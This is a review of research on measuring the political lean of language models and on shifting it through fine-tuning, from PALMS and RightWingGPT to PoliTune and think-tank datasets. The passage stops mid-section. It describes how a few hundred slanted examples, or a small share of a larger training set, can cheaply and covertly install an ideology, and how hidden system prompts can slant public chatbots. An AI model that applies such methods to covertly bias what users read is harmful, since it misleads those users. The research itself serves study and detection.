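# How cheaply fine-tuning installs or removes political and national values in language models

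## How a model gets its political values and how they are measured

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next short piece. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Alibaba build chat assistants on these models, and people ask the assistants political questions, such as whether a tax is fair, how to argue for a law, or what happened in an event that governments dispute. On standard questionnaires, most assistants give answers that are left of centre and socially liberal. Many models made in China also avoid certain subjects or repeat the Chinese government's account of them.

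Fine-tuning, or further training on a comparatively small, selected dataset, can change a model's political tendencies. Researchers have shifted a model's answers to the left or right with a few hundred examples, and companies have retrained Chinese models such as DeepSeek-R1 to remove most of the Chinese government's positions from their answers. Whether these results show that a model's political values are weakly ingrained depends on how the model acquired them and on what the tests can detect.

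### From raw text to assistant

A new model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, start out random. Pretraining, by far the largest stage of training, adjusts them over a huge corpus of web pages, books and other text so that the model assigns a higher probability to the word that comes next. The corpus contains a lot of political argument, so a model that learns to predict how a conservative editorial or a union leaflet continues also learns a good deal about how each side reasons. The result is a base model, which completes documents. When a user types a question, it may answer, or it may continue with more questions as though the text were an exam paper.

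Post-training turns a base model into an assistant. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which people or another model write requests with good answers, and training raises the probability of those answers. The calculation is the same as in pretraining, but on far less text. Preference tuning comes next. An annotator or a second model picks the better of two answers to the same request, and training makes answers like it more likely and answers like the other less likely. In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers first train a separate model to predict the annotators' choices, then tune the assistant to score highly on those predictions. A newer method, direct preference optimisation, trains the assistant directly on the pairs. Either step can introduce political habits unintentionally. If annotators regularly prefer answers in which the assistant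 disclaims political opinions, the assistant will learn to disclaim them.

It is less clear which training stage produces the leftward lean. In *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, Rozado (2024) gave eleven political tests to 24 chat models and five base models. The chat models scored left of centre on most of the tests, while the base models scored close to the middle. This difference would suggest that the lean comes from post-training, but the base models often answered incoherently. Rozado calls the comparison inconclusive and notes that the lean may come from the pretraining text and only become visible once a model has learned to answer questions.

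Full fine-tuning updates every weight, which for a large model takes a lot of expensive hardware. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) needs less because it leaves each original weight matrix W fixed and trains only two thin matrices, B and A. A layer that used to compute Wx now computes Wx + BAx, usually with a scaling factor on the second term. For example, a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million parameters. A rank-16 adapter for it consists of a 4,096 by 16 matrix and a 16 by 4,096 matrix, which together have 131,072 parameters, or about 0.8 per cent as many. The adapter can change the layer's output along at most sixteen directions, but developers normally attach adapters to several matrices in every layer, and the combined effect on the model's answers can be large.

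Fine-tuning with LoRA can train much more than one per cent of a model's parameters. Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, used it on a small Llama model from Meta and trained 285 million parameters, 27 per cent of the total by their count. Only about 22.5 million of these were in the LoRA adapters. The rest were in the model's output layer, which their settings retrained in full.

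### What a political value can be in a model

A political value in a model is a disposition to give certain answers when asked for an opinion, take certain sides when writing for a user, or act in certain ways when making a decision. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) write of values "manifested in" models and deliberately avoid claiming that models have them. A base model can continue a text in almost anyone's voice. Post-training narrows that range to a default character, which is what a test can hope to measure. In the models Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues tested, even this default was only partly fixed. The models' opinions on some propositions stayed the same however the prompt was worded, but on others each answer looked more like a draw from a distribution.

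A prompt alone can move a model's answers away from its default politics. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) told eight Gemma and Qwen models to answer in assigned political roles, such as a right-wing libertarian or a left-wing authoritarian. The larger models mostly complied, except when told to answer as a left-wing authoritarian. In that role, excluding the smallest model, 74 per cent of economic answers pointed in the requested direction, but only 48 per cent of social answers did, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Role prompts can change a model's answers without changing its weights, so evidence that fine-tuning has moved a model's politics has to come from prompts that assign no role.

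The three dispositions can also differ from one another. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, had 66 models fill in Smartvote, a Swiss questionnaire that matches voters with candidates, and then asked nine leading models to vote yes or no on 48 real federal referenda. One of the nine refused almost every referendum in the main condition and was excluded. On the questionnaire, the models agreed most with left-wing parties and less with parties further right. The rank correlation between a party's left-right position and its agreement with the model averaged −0.77. On the referenda, agreement peaked around the centre, and the correlation was +0.34.

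Part of that shift may have little to do with left and right. Grok voted no on 94 per cent of the proposals and Mistral's model on 83 per cent, and both rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates. A model that rejects most changes will disagree most with the parties that propose them. The comparison covers eight models, and the answer format changed from a four-point scale to yes or no. Voting in a prompt also differs from acting in the world. Still, the result is a good reason not to infer a model's behaviour from its questionnaire score.

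### Refusing, misstating, framing and taking sides

Suppose a user asks whether the state should abolish capital punishment. The assistant may refuse by declining or deflecting the question. It may state a falsehood, for instance that no democracy still executes anyone. It may say only true things but frame the issue by spending four paragraphs on wrongful convictions and one line on the victims. Or it may take a stance and recommend abolition. An answer can do several of these at once, and a reader can't tell which from a single political score.

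How often a model refuses depends heavily on the request. In Barmettler's referendum test, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 98 per cent of the German questions when the prompt contained only a short summary, and 13 per cent when it contained the full official booklet. The type of task also matters. Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026), in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, asked six recent models to write essays, speeches, letters and similar texts on Swedish election issues, and they refused in under 1 per cent of their answers.

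Framing is the hardest of the four to see because each sentence can pass a fact-check. In *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses*, Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan (2026) put 28 debate questions to eight models, three of them Chinese, and compared the answers with a fixed list of arguments for and against. They recorded which arguments each answer asserted, how many words it gave each one and which came first. All eight models gave more space to socially libertarian and economically left arguments than expected from the make-up of the list. On social questions, 62.5 per cent of answers opened with a libertarian argument. Answers that opened with an authoritarian argument did so to rebut it in 9.6 per cent of cases, compared with 2.0 per cent for libertarian openings. The economic finding is weaker because only nine of the topics concern economics.

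Training a model to stop refusing reveals answers that the refusals had hidden, and these may be accurate, false or slanted. A lower refusal rate is therefore not evidence that the model's views have changed. A model can also stop stating a position while its choice of arguments stays the same.

### Questionnaires

The most common measure is the Political Compass Test, a public online quiz with 62 propositions such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". Respondents choose one of four answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. A weighted sum of the answers gives two scores between −10 and +10, one from economic left to right and one from libertarian to authoritarian. The 24 chat models Rozado tested averaged −3.7 on the economic scale and −4.2 on the other, placing them on the libertarian left.

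The website keeps its weights secret, but Debevc and colleagues recovered them by submitting 372 random answer sheets and fitting a linear model to the results. Only 18 propositions count towards the economic axis and 43 towards the social one, and a single economic answer moves its coordinate more than twice as far as a social answer. This makes the results easy to skew. A model that always picks the first option scores +4.36 on the social axis and appears firmly authoritarian. If the researcher shuffles the order of the options and averages the scores, the same model scores zero and appears moderate.

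A score near zero can therefore come from moderate opinions, from strong ones that cancel out, or from a failure to understand the question. To tell these apart, Debevc and colleagues also measured the share of individual answers that leaned towards the libertarian left. The share was 50 per cent for the smallest Gemma model, which is what guessing would give, and about 70 per cent for the largest. When they told the largest model to be a centrist, it chose the extreme options far less often, but its answers still leaned the same way at nearly the same rate (64 and 71 per cent on the two axes).

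*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) acknowledges that fixed choices lose much of what a model would say in free text, but uses the test because it gives a consistent basis for large comparisons. Some researchers add a second test from another political system. For example, *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) also tests its fine-tuned GPT models with a German party-matching questionnaire.

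### Free text, judges and human yardsticks

Researchers can instead let the model write and then classify the text. Because there is too much text for people to read, they use an LLM judge, a language model that labels each answer. *IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) turned requests that real users had sent to chatbots into 3,916 templates ("write a blog about ...") and combined these with 212 political issues in three framings, which gives 2.49 million prompts. Its judge rates each text on a five-step scale from "only pro" to "only con", with a sixth label for refusals. On 500 answers that two of the researchers had labelled by hand, the judge scored 0.77 out of 1 on a standard accuracy measure, and 0.88 when only the direction counted.

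Eight models answered a reduced set of these prompts. Each model gave the same kind of answer at least half the time on 70 per cent or more of the neutrally worded issues. Consistently neutral answers count towards that figure, but GPT-4o-mini's consistent answer was positive or negative on 111 of the 212 issues. Only a minority of those 111 are issues like domestic violence, where few people would want a balanced answer.

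Comparing a model's answers with human data shows where it stands relative to people. The measures above do not, and neither does the zero point of the Political Compass, which is not tied to the average voter of any country. Earlier studies gave models questions from large surveys, such as the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes series, and compared their answers with those of the human respondents. On 20 of the IssueBench issues, all eight models were closer to the opinions of Democratic than of Republican voters in the United States. Bruinsma and colleagues compared six models with eight Swedish parties. All six were numerically closest to the Social Democrats, but none of the differences between parties survived a correction for multiple comparisons, and the human check of the judge was unfinished. Comparing a model with only two parties can make a lean look like partisanship when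 a comparison with more parties would show a less clear alignment.

### Objections to forced answers, and replies

Of the twelve studies that had used the Political Compass on language models by early 2024, ten forced the model to choose an option. When Röttger and colleagues tested ten models without forcing a choice, four never gave a valid answer, and even the most compliant model gave no valid answer to about a quarter of the propositions. They also varied the wording. GPT-3.5 scored (−1.5, −1.9) when asked how it "perceives" the proposition and (−3.2, −4.4) when asked to "state" its opinion, a larger gap than the one between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the same chart.

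Finally, the models were asked to write free text, such as a blog post, that took a clear stance. On 19 of the 62 propositions, GPT-3.5 mostly agreed in the multiple-choice format but mostly disagreed in free text. A Mistral model did the same on 23. Neither model went from mostly disagreeing to mostly agreeing on any proposition. This pattern is consistent with a bias towards agreeing in multiple-choice formats, a risk that *Framing the Narrative* (2026) gives as a reason to collect open text as well.

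Rozado replies that the models' scores are too consistent to be arbitrary. Across ten retakes of each test, with randomly varied wording around each question, the typical score varied by about 8 per cent, and most of the eleven tests agreed on the direction of the political lean. Barmettler cites a 2026 analysis in which the identity of the model explained over 90 per cent of the variance in scores and the phrasing under 2 per cent. Rozado accepts the criticism that the tests force models to choose from fixed answers.

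The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Both models in the paraphrase experiment stayed in the libertarian-left quadrant, and the free-text studies of 2025 and 2026 found a lean in much the same direction. But the critics did undermine the exact coordinates, and any claim about a single issue that rests on one format. This is tolerable in fine-tuning experiments if the researcher uses identical prompts before and after training and the shift is large. A shift of one or two points on the Compass, measured with a single prompt, could be noise. Debevc and colleagues, who averaged over 300 test configurations per condition, found that changing only the language of the question often moved a score by 0.5 to 0.8 points.

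Base models are harder to test because they often fail to answer coherently. Rozado got invalid answers from them 42 per cent of the time, against 11 per cent for chat models. When a judge did assign a stance to a base model's answer, a human reader agreed in only 56 per cent of cases. The resulting scores were mostly indistinguishable from those produced by random answers. Researchers can reduce the problem by putting a few sample questions and answers in the prompt (few-shot prompting) or by reading off the probability of each option, but neither method makes incoherent answers evidence of a centrist outlook. Training that only teaches a model to answer coherently can therefore move its score away from zero, and that movement is easy to mistake for a new opinion.

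A third problem is that many ordinary assistants avoid taking sides. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) objects that a forced questionnaire records a preference even for a model that would tell a real user it has none, and proposes conversations over several turns. *PoliticsBench* (2026) uses role-play for a similar reason. A model can also avoid taking sides without refusing to answer. When Röttger and colleagues read 100 of their invalid answers, 95 contained a statement that the model could not hold an opinion, but 63 went on to argue both sides, 22 argued one side, and only 6 were outright refusals.

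### Measuring avoidance separately: the 2025 item-response study

Wachter and colleagues tried to fix the test by measuring avoidance separately. They wrote 105 statements on taxation, abortion, guns, migration and similar American controversies, had eight experts and peers review them, and let the models respond in free text. A judge model then sorted each response into one of four grades of agreement or "prefer not to answer".

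The statistics come from item response theory, which examiners use to score tests whose questions differ in difficulty. In the first stage the probability that a model avoids a given statement is

P(avoid) = e^{a(θ − b)} / (1 + e^{a(θ − b)})

Here θ is the model's general tendency to avoid taking a side, b is the value of θ at which the model is 50% likely to avoid this particular statement, and a measures how sharply the statement separates models that avoid it from models that answer. A second stage estimates a left–right position using only the responses that took a side. It lets the step from "agree" to "strongly agree" be larger for one statement than for another, so a blunt statement and a mild one no longer count equally, as they would in a simple tally.

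Such a scale requires respondents whose politics the researcher already knows. To create them, the team fine-tuned a liberal and a conservative version of both GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.2 1B. The training examples covered the twelve topics of a psychological scale of American conservatism, with answers of a sentence or two. Sixteen examples were enough for the liberal Llama and 33 for the conservative one, with 20 passes over each set.

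| Model | Share of "prefer not to answer" |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, original | 92.55% |
| GPT-3.5, liberal version | 0.42% |
| GPT-3.5, conservative version | 1.66% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, original | 55.02% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, liberal version | 3.54% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, conservative version | 12.56% |

Both original models fell between their partisan versions on the left–right scale. Wachter and colleagues conclude that off-the-shelf models mostly avoid ideological questions and are less partisan than earlier work claimed.

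The first half of that conclusion is better supported than the second. The scale is relative to two models trained to be partisan, as the paper acknowledges, so a position between them doesn't show that a model is centrist. The original GPT-3.5's position is based on only the roughly 7 per cent of responses in which it took a side. The answer scale has no option for a balanced discussion, so even-handed replies were presumably recorded as "prefer not to answer", along with real refusals. The 630 responses to each statement come from only six models, sampled 105 times each, although the method was built for many independent test-takers. The paper describes the study as a pilot, limited to American politics and English.

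Its table of avoidance rates may matter more for the study of fine-tuning than the scale does. At most a few dozen short examples turned a model that almost never took sides into one that almost always does. Experimenters who give a model a forced-choice questionnaire before and after such training will see only a move to the left or right, not that the model has also stopped avoiding the question.

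## Installing a partisan outlook with a small dataset

### Eighty answers and GPT-3

Researchers changed a model's answers with a few dozen examples well before ChatGPT was released. In *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, Solaiman and Dennison (2021) retrained GPT-3 at OpenAI to respond better on sensitive subjects. GPT-3 was a base model, and its completions about women, Muslims or Black people were sometimes abusive. Solaiman and Dennison first wrote a position on each of eight subjects, including health, injustice, terrorism and political opinion. Their position on politics was "Nonpartisan unless undermining human rights or law", but the same procedure would also work for building a partisan model.

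They then wrote 80 questions and hired a professional writer to answer them in 40 to 340 words each. Seventy of the questions were on broad topics such as history, science and government policy ("Why doesn't San Francisco build more housing?"). The other ten were on subjects where GPT-3 had done badly. One of these was about what makes a person beautiful, and the writer answered that standards differ between people, cultures and generations. The 80 answers can't have totalled more than about 27,000 words. Solaiman and Dennison trained eight sizes of GPT-3, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on them for two epochs (passes over the data).

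They measured the effect with 40 test questions, five on each subject. Each model answered every question three times. Three human raters scored how well each answer matched the written position, without knowing which model had produced it. The retrained models did significantly better on every subject, and larger models improved more. The largest lost little of its general ability. Its scores on 12 of 18 capability tests stayed within 1 per cent of the original, and no score changed by more than 3 per cent.

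Any well-written text might improve a model trained on raw web pages, whatever values the text expressed. To test this, Solaiman and Dennison trained a second set of models on 100 extracts from books and Wikipedia, matched in length to the 80 answers. In the largest size, this control model's toxicity score was between those of the original and the retrained model, so good prose accounts for part of the improvement and the content of the answers for the rest.

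Of the 40 test questions, 34 had no close counterpart in the training data, so the models can't have been repeating memorised answers to most of them. Solaiman and Dennison suspect that GPT-3 was extrapolating from pretraining text that showed the same attitudes, and add that the method could in theory support nearly any position. If they are right, training on the 80 answers mostly selected an attitude that GPT-3 could already imitate, which would help explain why so few were enough. The training also had unintended effects, such as changing the largest model's most common descriptive word when completing sentences about Muslims from "Brotherhood" to "Heterosexual".

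### RightWingGPT

The first well-known partisan model appeared within three months of ChatGPT's release. In *Danger in the Machine*, Rozado (2023) gave ChatGPT 15 political orientation tests, and it scored left of centre on 14. Rozado then tried to build a model with the opposite leaning, using Davinci, a large OpenAI model in the GPT-3 family that shared a recent ancestor with ChatGPT.

According to Rozado's announcement, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *RightWingGPT* (2023), he designed the model to favour the traditional family, Christian morality, low taxes and free markets, and to oppose drug legalisation. It was also meant to support military intervention abroad, be reflexively patriotic, and accept some loss of civil liberties in return for protection from crime and terrorism. Rozado chose these views so that the model's position on the political chart would roughly mirror ChatGPT's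 across the diagonal.

The training data started with 354 right-leaning answers to questions from 11 political tests. Rozado added longer answers to open political questions, drawing on views common among Republican voters and on writers such as Thomas Sowell, Milton Friedman and Roger Scruton. *Danger in the Machine* gives the number of longer answers as 224, but the original announcement, as quoted in the forum thread *The Crazy Years*, gives 489. Another OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, then rephrased the questions and answers to bring the total to 5,282 pairs. By either count, these came from fewer than a thousand original answers, with about six to nine versions of each. Computing for trials, training and testing cost less than $300 in total.

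RightWingGPT consistently gave right-of-centre answers on political tests. Rozado also let selected people talk to it in a private demonstration, and all of them agreed that it leaned right. The evidence has two gaps. First, Rozado compared the model with ChatGPT, not with Davinci before the training. If Davinci started nearer the centre than ChatGPT, which seems likely because base models tend to score near the centre, the comparison overstates the effect of the 5,282 training pairs. Second, much of the training data consisted of answers to political tests. Rozado says he evaluated the model on different tests, but political quizzes cover the same few controversies, and a model that had learned stock replies on abortion and tax would score right of centre on most of them.

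### A left, a right and a depolarising model

In 2024 Rozado repeated the exercise with GPT-3.5, using OpenAI's commercial fine-tuning service to train three versions for two epochs each on much larger datasets than before. Tokens, in the last column of the table, are the words and word fragments that a model reads.

| Model | Main human-written sources | Text snippets | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
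| LeftWingGPT | *The Atlantic*, *The New Yorker*; books by Bill McKibben and Joseph Stiglitz | 34,434 | 7.6 million |
| RightWingGPT (second version) | *National Review*, *The American Conservative*; books by Roger Scruton and Thomas Sowell | 31,848 | 6.8 million |
| DepolarizingGPT | The Institute for Cultural Evolution, a think tank; Steve McIntosh's book *Developmental Politics* | 14,293 | 17.1 million |

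Rozado used GPT-3.5 to generate the rest of the training text. He prompted it to answer political questions from the left, from the right, or in a way that tried to reconcile the two, and then trained it on the answers. GPT-3.5 could therefore already write convincingly as a partisan of either side when prompted, and the training made it do so without such a prompt.

On the four tests that Rozado charts, RightWingGPT's scores moved to the right of centre, and LeftWingGPT's moved about as far to the left. DepolarizingGPT scored nearer the centre. The other seven tests gave similar results. According to Rozado, DepolarizingGPT's central score came from moderate positions on most topics, not from opposing answers that cancelled out.

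Training two opposed models from the same starting point improves on the 2023 design. If fine-tuning only disturbed a model's scores or made it more willing to answer, there would be no reason for one version to move left and the other right.

### PoliTune and the trouble with raw posts

In *PoliTune*, Agiza, Mostagir and Reda (2024) did the same with two small open-weight models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. They took right-leaning text from Truth Social, a platform with a conservative audience, and left-leaning text from political forums on Reddit. A much larger model, Llama 3 70B, graded each post: 0 if it had no political content, 1 if it came from the wrong side, 2 if it could express the intended ideology and 3 if it did so strongly.

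Training directly on such text barely changed the models' positions on the Political Compass, possibly because it teaches a model to continue posts, while the test consists of questions to answer. So Agiza and colleagues had Llama 3 70B write, for each post, an instruction that the post could plausibly answer. Training on the resulting 9,000 right-leaning and 11,000 left-leaning examples shifted both models.

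But the models also picked up the posts' bad writing. One retrained Llama, asked whether controlling inflation matters more than controlling unemployment, answered in lower case that it strongly agreed because unemployment is a sign of a bad economy. A left-trained Mistral described itself as a libertarian and ended its answer with the stray words "can't afford it".

For the final version, Llama 3 70B wrote the answers as well, using the posts only as a seed. For each instruction, it wrote one answer from the intended side and one from the opposing side. In one right-leaning example, the instruction is to explain how to ensure that sources on geopolitical history are credible. The preferred answer relies on primary documents, Fox News, Breitbart, and think tanks that share the speaker's values, such as the Heritage Foundation and the Cato Institute. The rejected answer cross-checks academic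 journals, fact-checking sites and several news outlets, including the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the BBC. A model trained on this pair learns both to prefer conservative sources and to choose sources because they agree with it.

Agiza and colleagues trained on 2,800 right-leaning and 2,300 left-leaning pairs with direct preference optimisation. For an instruction with preferred answer y₊ and rejected answer y₋, training reduces the quantity

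loss = −log σ( β [ log(p(y₊)/p₀(y₊)) − log(p(y₋)/p₀(y₋)) ] )

Here p is the probability the model in training gives an answer, p₀ is the probability the original model gave it, and σ is a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the model comes to favour the preferred answer over the rejected one by more than the original did. The constant β sets how far the model must move from the original before moving further does little to reduce the loss. It was set to 0.1, low enough that the model had to move a long way. Both answers address the same instruction, often in nearly the same words, so they differ mostly in their politics. The training ran on a single graphics processor (GPU) with LoRA adapters of rank 16.

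The models trained on pairs wrote in full, organised paragraphs. GPT-4 graded their politics on a scale from 0 (strongly left) to 20 (strongly right). During training, the scores of the right-trained models rose towards 20 and the score of the left-trained Llama fell. Their Political Compass results shifted in the same directions. But GPT-4's grades are based on answers to only four prompts, about the Republican Party, Donald Trump, Bernie Sanders and the model's own ideology, and each prompt comes close to asking the model which side it is on.

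### Smaller datasets and finer positions

*How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?* (2024) reports clear ideological shifts in Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5 after training on 1,000 question-and-answer pairs, and even after only 100. The shift persisted when the slanted pairs made up 2 per cent of a larger training set. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own documents could therefore change the model's politics unintentionally if a small part of the material is one-sided. Such work can also be very cheap. Wachter and colleagues spent under 10 dollars on OpenAI's models in their whole study.

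In *Probing the Subtle Ideological Manipulation of Large Language Models*, Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2025) aimed for more precision than earlier work. They trained separate versions of Phi-2, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B for five American positions: progressive left, left-wing, centre, right-wing and conservative right. They collected about 250,000 statements by 447 politicians and scored each politician from 0 to 1 based on whose bills they had co-sponsored. A clustering algorithm then divided the scores into five groups. GPT-4o rewrote the statements as first-person opinions, so that "Abolish the death penalty" became "I believe the death penalty should be abolished", and GPT-4 wrote a neutral question for each. After cleaning, each position had between 2,093 and 6,843 pairs.

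Neighbouring positions are hard to tell apart, so Paschalides and colleagues also made the models rank sets of five statements on one issue, one from each position. They chose the sets with the score

score(q) = Σ c(qᵢ, qⱼ) · wᵢⱼ

which adds up all ten pairs of statements in a set. The term c is the probability, according to a separate language model, that two statements contradict each other. The weight w is −1 for neighbouring positions and otherwise equals the distance between them, from 2 to 4. A set scores highly if its extremes clash and its neighbours don't. The program kept swapping statements in and out as long as the score improved.

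Each model learned a broad political side first, then a specific position. Training used a single GPU with 16 gigabytes of memory. *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models* (2025) describes changing the stance of four models on a single GPU with 48 gigabytes. A hobbyist could afford to rent either GPU by the hour.

Paschalides and colleagues tested the models on rankings they had held back from training, on political quizzes, and on 1,000 bills from the US Congress. For each bill, the model decided whether to co-sponsor it, and the researchers scored its decisions with the same calculation they had used to place the real politicians. They report that the fine-tuned models adopted the five positions much better than the original models did when a prompt named the ideology. The bill test is the most interesting of the three because the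 models had not been trained to make such decisions. However, the prompt stated the party of each bill's sponsor, so a model that had learned only to back Republicans would look conservative regardless of what the bills contained.

*Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (July 2026) describes the smallest recent datasets for a more capable model. It reports training GPT-4.1 on either 147 policy explainers from the Tax Foundation, the Heritage Foundation and the Cato Institute, or 92 from the Economic Policy Institute and the Center for American Progress. These are ordinary think-tank texts, dry and factually defensible, that no model had written or rewritten. A judge model scored the retrained models' answers from 0 (right) to 1 (left). The conservative texts moved the average 0.07 to the right and the progressive ones moved it 0.11 to the left, including on subjects the texts barely covered.

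Those shifts are modest compared with the wholesale conversion that the 2023 and 2024 models appeared to show. The change was much larger on prompts designed to draw out extreme views. The original GPT-4.1 gave highly extreme answers to 0.4 per cent of them, and the rate rose to 5.1 per cent after fine-tuning on the progressive texts and to 24.7 per cent after fine-tuning on the conservative ones.

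### Partisan chatbots open to the public

Anyone could question Rozado's three GPT-3.5 models through a website called DepolarizingGPT, which is billed as "The 3-Answer Political AI". Rozado built all three by retraining an existing model. He built the 2023 RightWingGPT the same way but showed it only to selected people.

However, an operator can make a public chatbot take sides without retraining it, by putting instructions in the system prompt, a text placed before every conversation that users normally don't see. According to *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, telling models to adopt a right-wing authoritarian persona moved every model tested toward that position on the Political Compass. A left-libertarian persona moved all the models with 70 billion or more parameters into the left-libertarian quadrant, while some smaller models gave mixed economic answers. GPT-5.1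 showed a similar pattern.

This seems to conflict with the finding of Paschalides and colleagues that prompts achieve little compared with fine-tuning. Model size probably explains the difference. Their largest model had 8 billion parameters, and they asked it to tell neighbouring ideologies apart, which is harder than landing in the correct quadrant of a chart. With a large current model, an operator who wants a plainly conservative or progressive chatbot may not need to retrain it. A user who sees only the answers can't easily tell which method produced them. If the model is open-weight, anyone can check by running it without the system prompt, which removes a slant that came from the prompt but not one that came from retraining.

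### Have the models learned only a tone?

Even if all of these scores are accurate, the training may not have installed an outlook. The models may have learned only to sound like partisans, or to give the expected answers to the kind of questions found in political quizzes. The scores might also have moved after training on any data.

Fine-tuning may well shift a model's political test scores even when the training text is not political. In *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four small models on four political and four neutral datasets, for tasks such as summarising and answering questions. They compared each result with the original model on both axes of the Compass, making 32 comparisons for each kind of data. The score changed significantly in 24 comparisons after political text and in 26 after neutral text. Scores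 on the 8 Values Test did not separate the two kinds of data either.

So a shift on the Compass after fine-tuning is not enough alone to show that a model has absorbed the politics of its training data. This problem is most serious for the first RightWingGPT, which had neither a neutral control nor a left-wing counterpart. It is less serious for the later experiments. Kamal and colleagues chose their political texts for their subject matter, without trying to pull the models to one side, and they counted significant changes without checking whether these pointed in a consistent direction. LeftWingGPT and the second RightWingGPT moved in opposite directions, as did the PoliTune models, and a general disturbance from fine-tuning can't easily produce that. Still, of the studies that set out to change a model's values, only PALMS included a control trained on neutral text from the start. Such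 a control would show how much of each partisan shift came from fine-tuning itself.

Memorised answers are easier to rule out, because researchers can ask for something that the training data didn't contain. PoliTune did little of this. Wachter and colleagues did test with free text, but their test statements covered much the same controversies as their training examples. The best evidence comes from Rozado (2025). *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* tested LeftWingGPT and RightWingGPT again, this time on tasks unlike a quiz. Each model wrote 30 policy recommendations on each of 27 topics and 15 short commentaries on each of 290 public figures. GPT-4o mini labelled the recommendations left, centrist or right, and the commentaries positive, neutral or negative. Both models mostly gave advice that fitted their intended side and wrote more positively about politicians and journalists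 who shared it, which memorised answers to quiz questions wouldn't explain.

Rozado also measured word choice, which bears directly on tone. From the speeches of members of Congress Rozado took the 1,000 two-word phrases most typical of each party, such as "gun violence" for Democrats and "balanced budget" for Republicans. The score for a model was

D(model, Democrats) − D(model, Republicans)

where D measures how much two sets of phrase frequencies differ. A negative score means that the model writes more like a Democrat. The method works tolerably on newspapers, where it correlated at 0.80 with outside ratings of 48 outlets' bias. LeftWingGPT scored well on the Democratic side, but RightWingGPT came out only slightly Republican, even though its policy advice was clearly right-wing.

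This result is weaker evidence against the sceptic than it first appears. A model that had learned only a manner of speaking should show it most in its phrases, and RightWingGPT did not. But all the ordinary chat models in the study, including GPT-3.5, wrote more like Democrats, so RightWingGPT's vocabulary had moved some distance to pass the midpoint between the parties. Rozado also suggests that Democratic phrases may be more common in everyday English. And GPT-4o mini, which judged the advice, may have responded partly to its tone.

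Fine-tuning can teach a political style. *ParliaBench* (2025) shows that models trained on British parliamentary speeches pick up party-specific language when the data contain clear stylistic signals. They did so more reliably for the Conservatives and Labour, who supplied 83 per cent of the training data, than for smaller parties. The aim was to sound authentic, so a model that mimicked a party's style well would have passed even if it expressed no consistent positions.

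Agiza and colleagues print an answer in which the model's vocabulary had moved left but its position had not. The answer comes from a Llama trained on preference pairs, evidently one of the left-leaning versions. The question is again whether controlling inflation matters more than controlling unemployment, and the model strongly agrees that it does, which is usually the view of the economic right. It argues that low inflation helps people left behind by decades of stagnant wages and promotes "a more equitable economy". One example can't show how often this happens, but a judge that read only the reasons would have marked the answer as left-wing.

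The think-tank experiment is harder to explain as mimicry. After GPT-4.1 was fine-tuned on the 147 conservative explainers, almost a quarter of its answers to the extreme-views prompts became highly extreme, in a register absent from the training texts. Copying only the explainers' tone would have made the model drier and more technical.

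## When training on one topic shifts a model's politics on others

Training GPT-4.1 on the conservative think-tank explainers, which were mostly about tax, also moved it to the right on the environment. This is a cross-domain shift, a change in a model's political lean on topics absent from its fine-tuning data. Companies usually test a fine-tuned model on the one job they trained it for, so a firm that trains an assistant on workplace policy has little reason to check its answers about policing.

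### One partisan topic at a time

In *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?*, Chen, He and colleagues built a dataset to test this spread, with about 1,000 questions on each of six topics: crime and guns, the economy, gender and sexuality, immigration, race, and science. GPT-4 generated the questions from Pew survey items and wrote a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer to each, in under 100 words and without naming a side. Chen and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5 on either the left-leaning or the right-leaning answers for one topic at a time, after removing any question that touched on the other five.

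GPT-4 labelled each retrained model's answers as left, neutral or right. The score is the share of right-leaning answers minus the share of left-leaning ones, from −1 (all left) to +1 (all right). Most scores moved in the intended direction, on the untrained topics as well as the trained one. For example, GPT-3.5 became strongly right-leaning on science after training only on right-leaning answers about race. The effect on untrained topics also depended on the direction of training. Llama 2 started out roughly neutral on immigration, and training on 100 left-leaning answers about gender moved its immigration score to about −0.7, while 100 right-leaning answers about gender barely changed it.

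To check whether the retrained models had only picked up partisan phrases that GPT-4 recognises on any subject, Chen and colleagues repeated the test with the Political Compass. They found the same pattern using the Compass's own scoring formula and then Claude as a second judge. The main test still has a weakness, because its prompt requested an answer reflecting "a distinct political ideology" and so made the model pick a side, as a forced-choice questionnaire does.

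### Economics, music and workplace advice

Chen and colleagues trained on openly political answers, whereas Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat, in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, used material that a company might choose for an ordinary purpose. Their main dataset has 200 technical questions about economics, such as what determines the best tax base. Claude Opus 4 answered each question three times: as a market-oriented economist, as an economist concerned with market failure and inequality, and in a balanced textbook manner. It was told to write dry academic prose and avoid parties, politicians and culture-war topics. An economist could defend either the right-leaning or the left-leaning answer on the tax base. The first favours taxing consumption because taxes on capital distort investment, while the second favours taxing capital income and wealth because the rich hold most of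 both.

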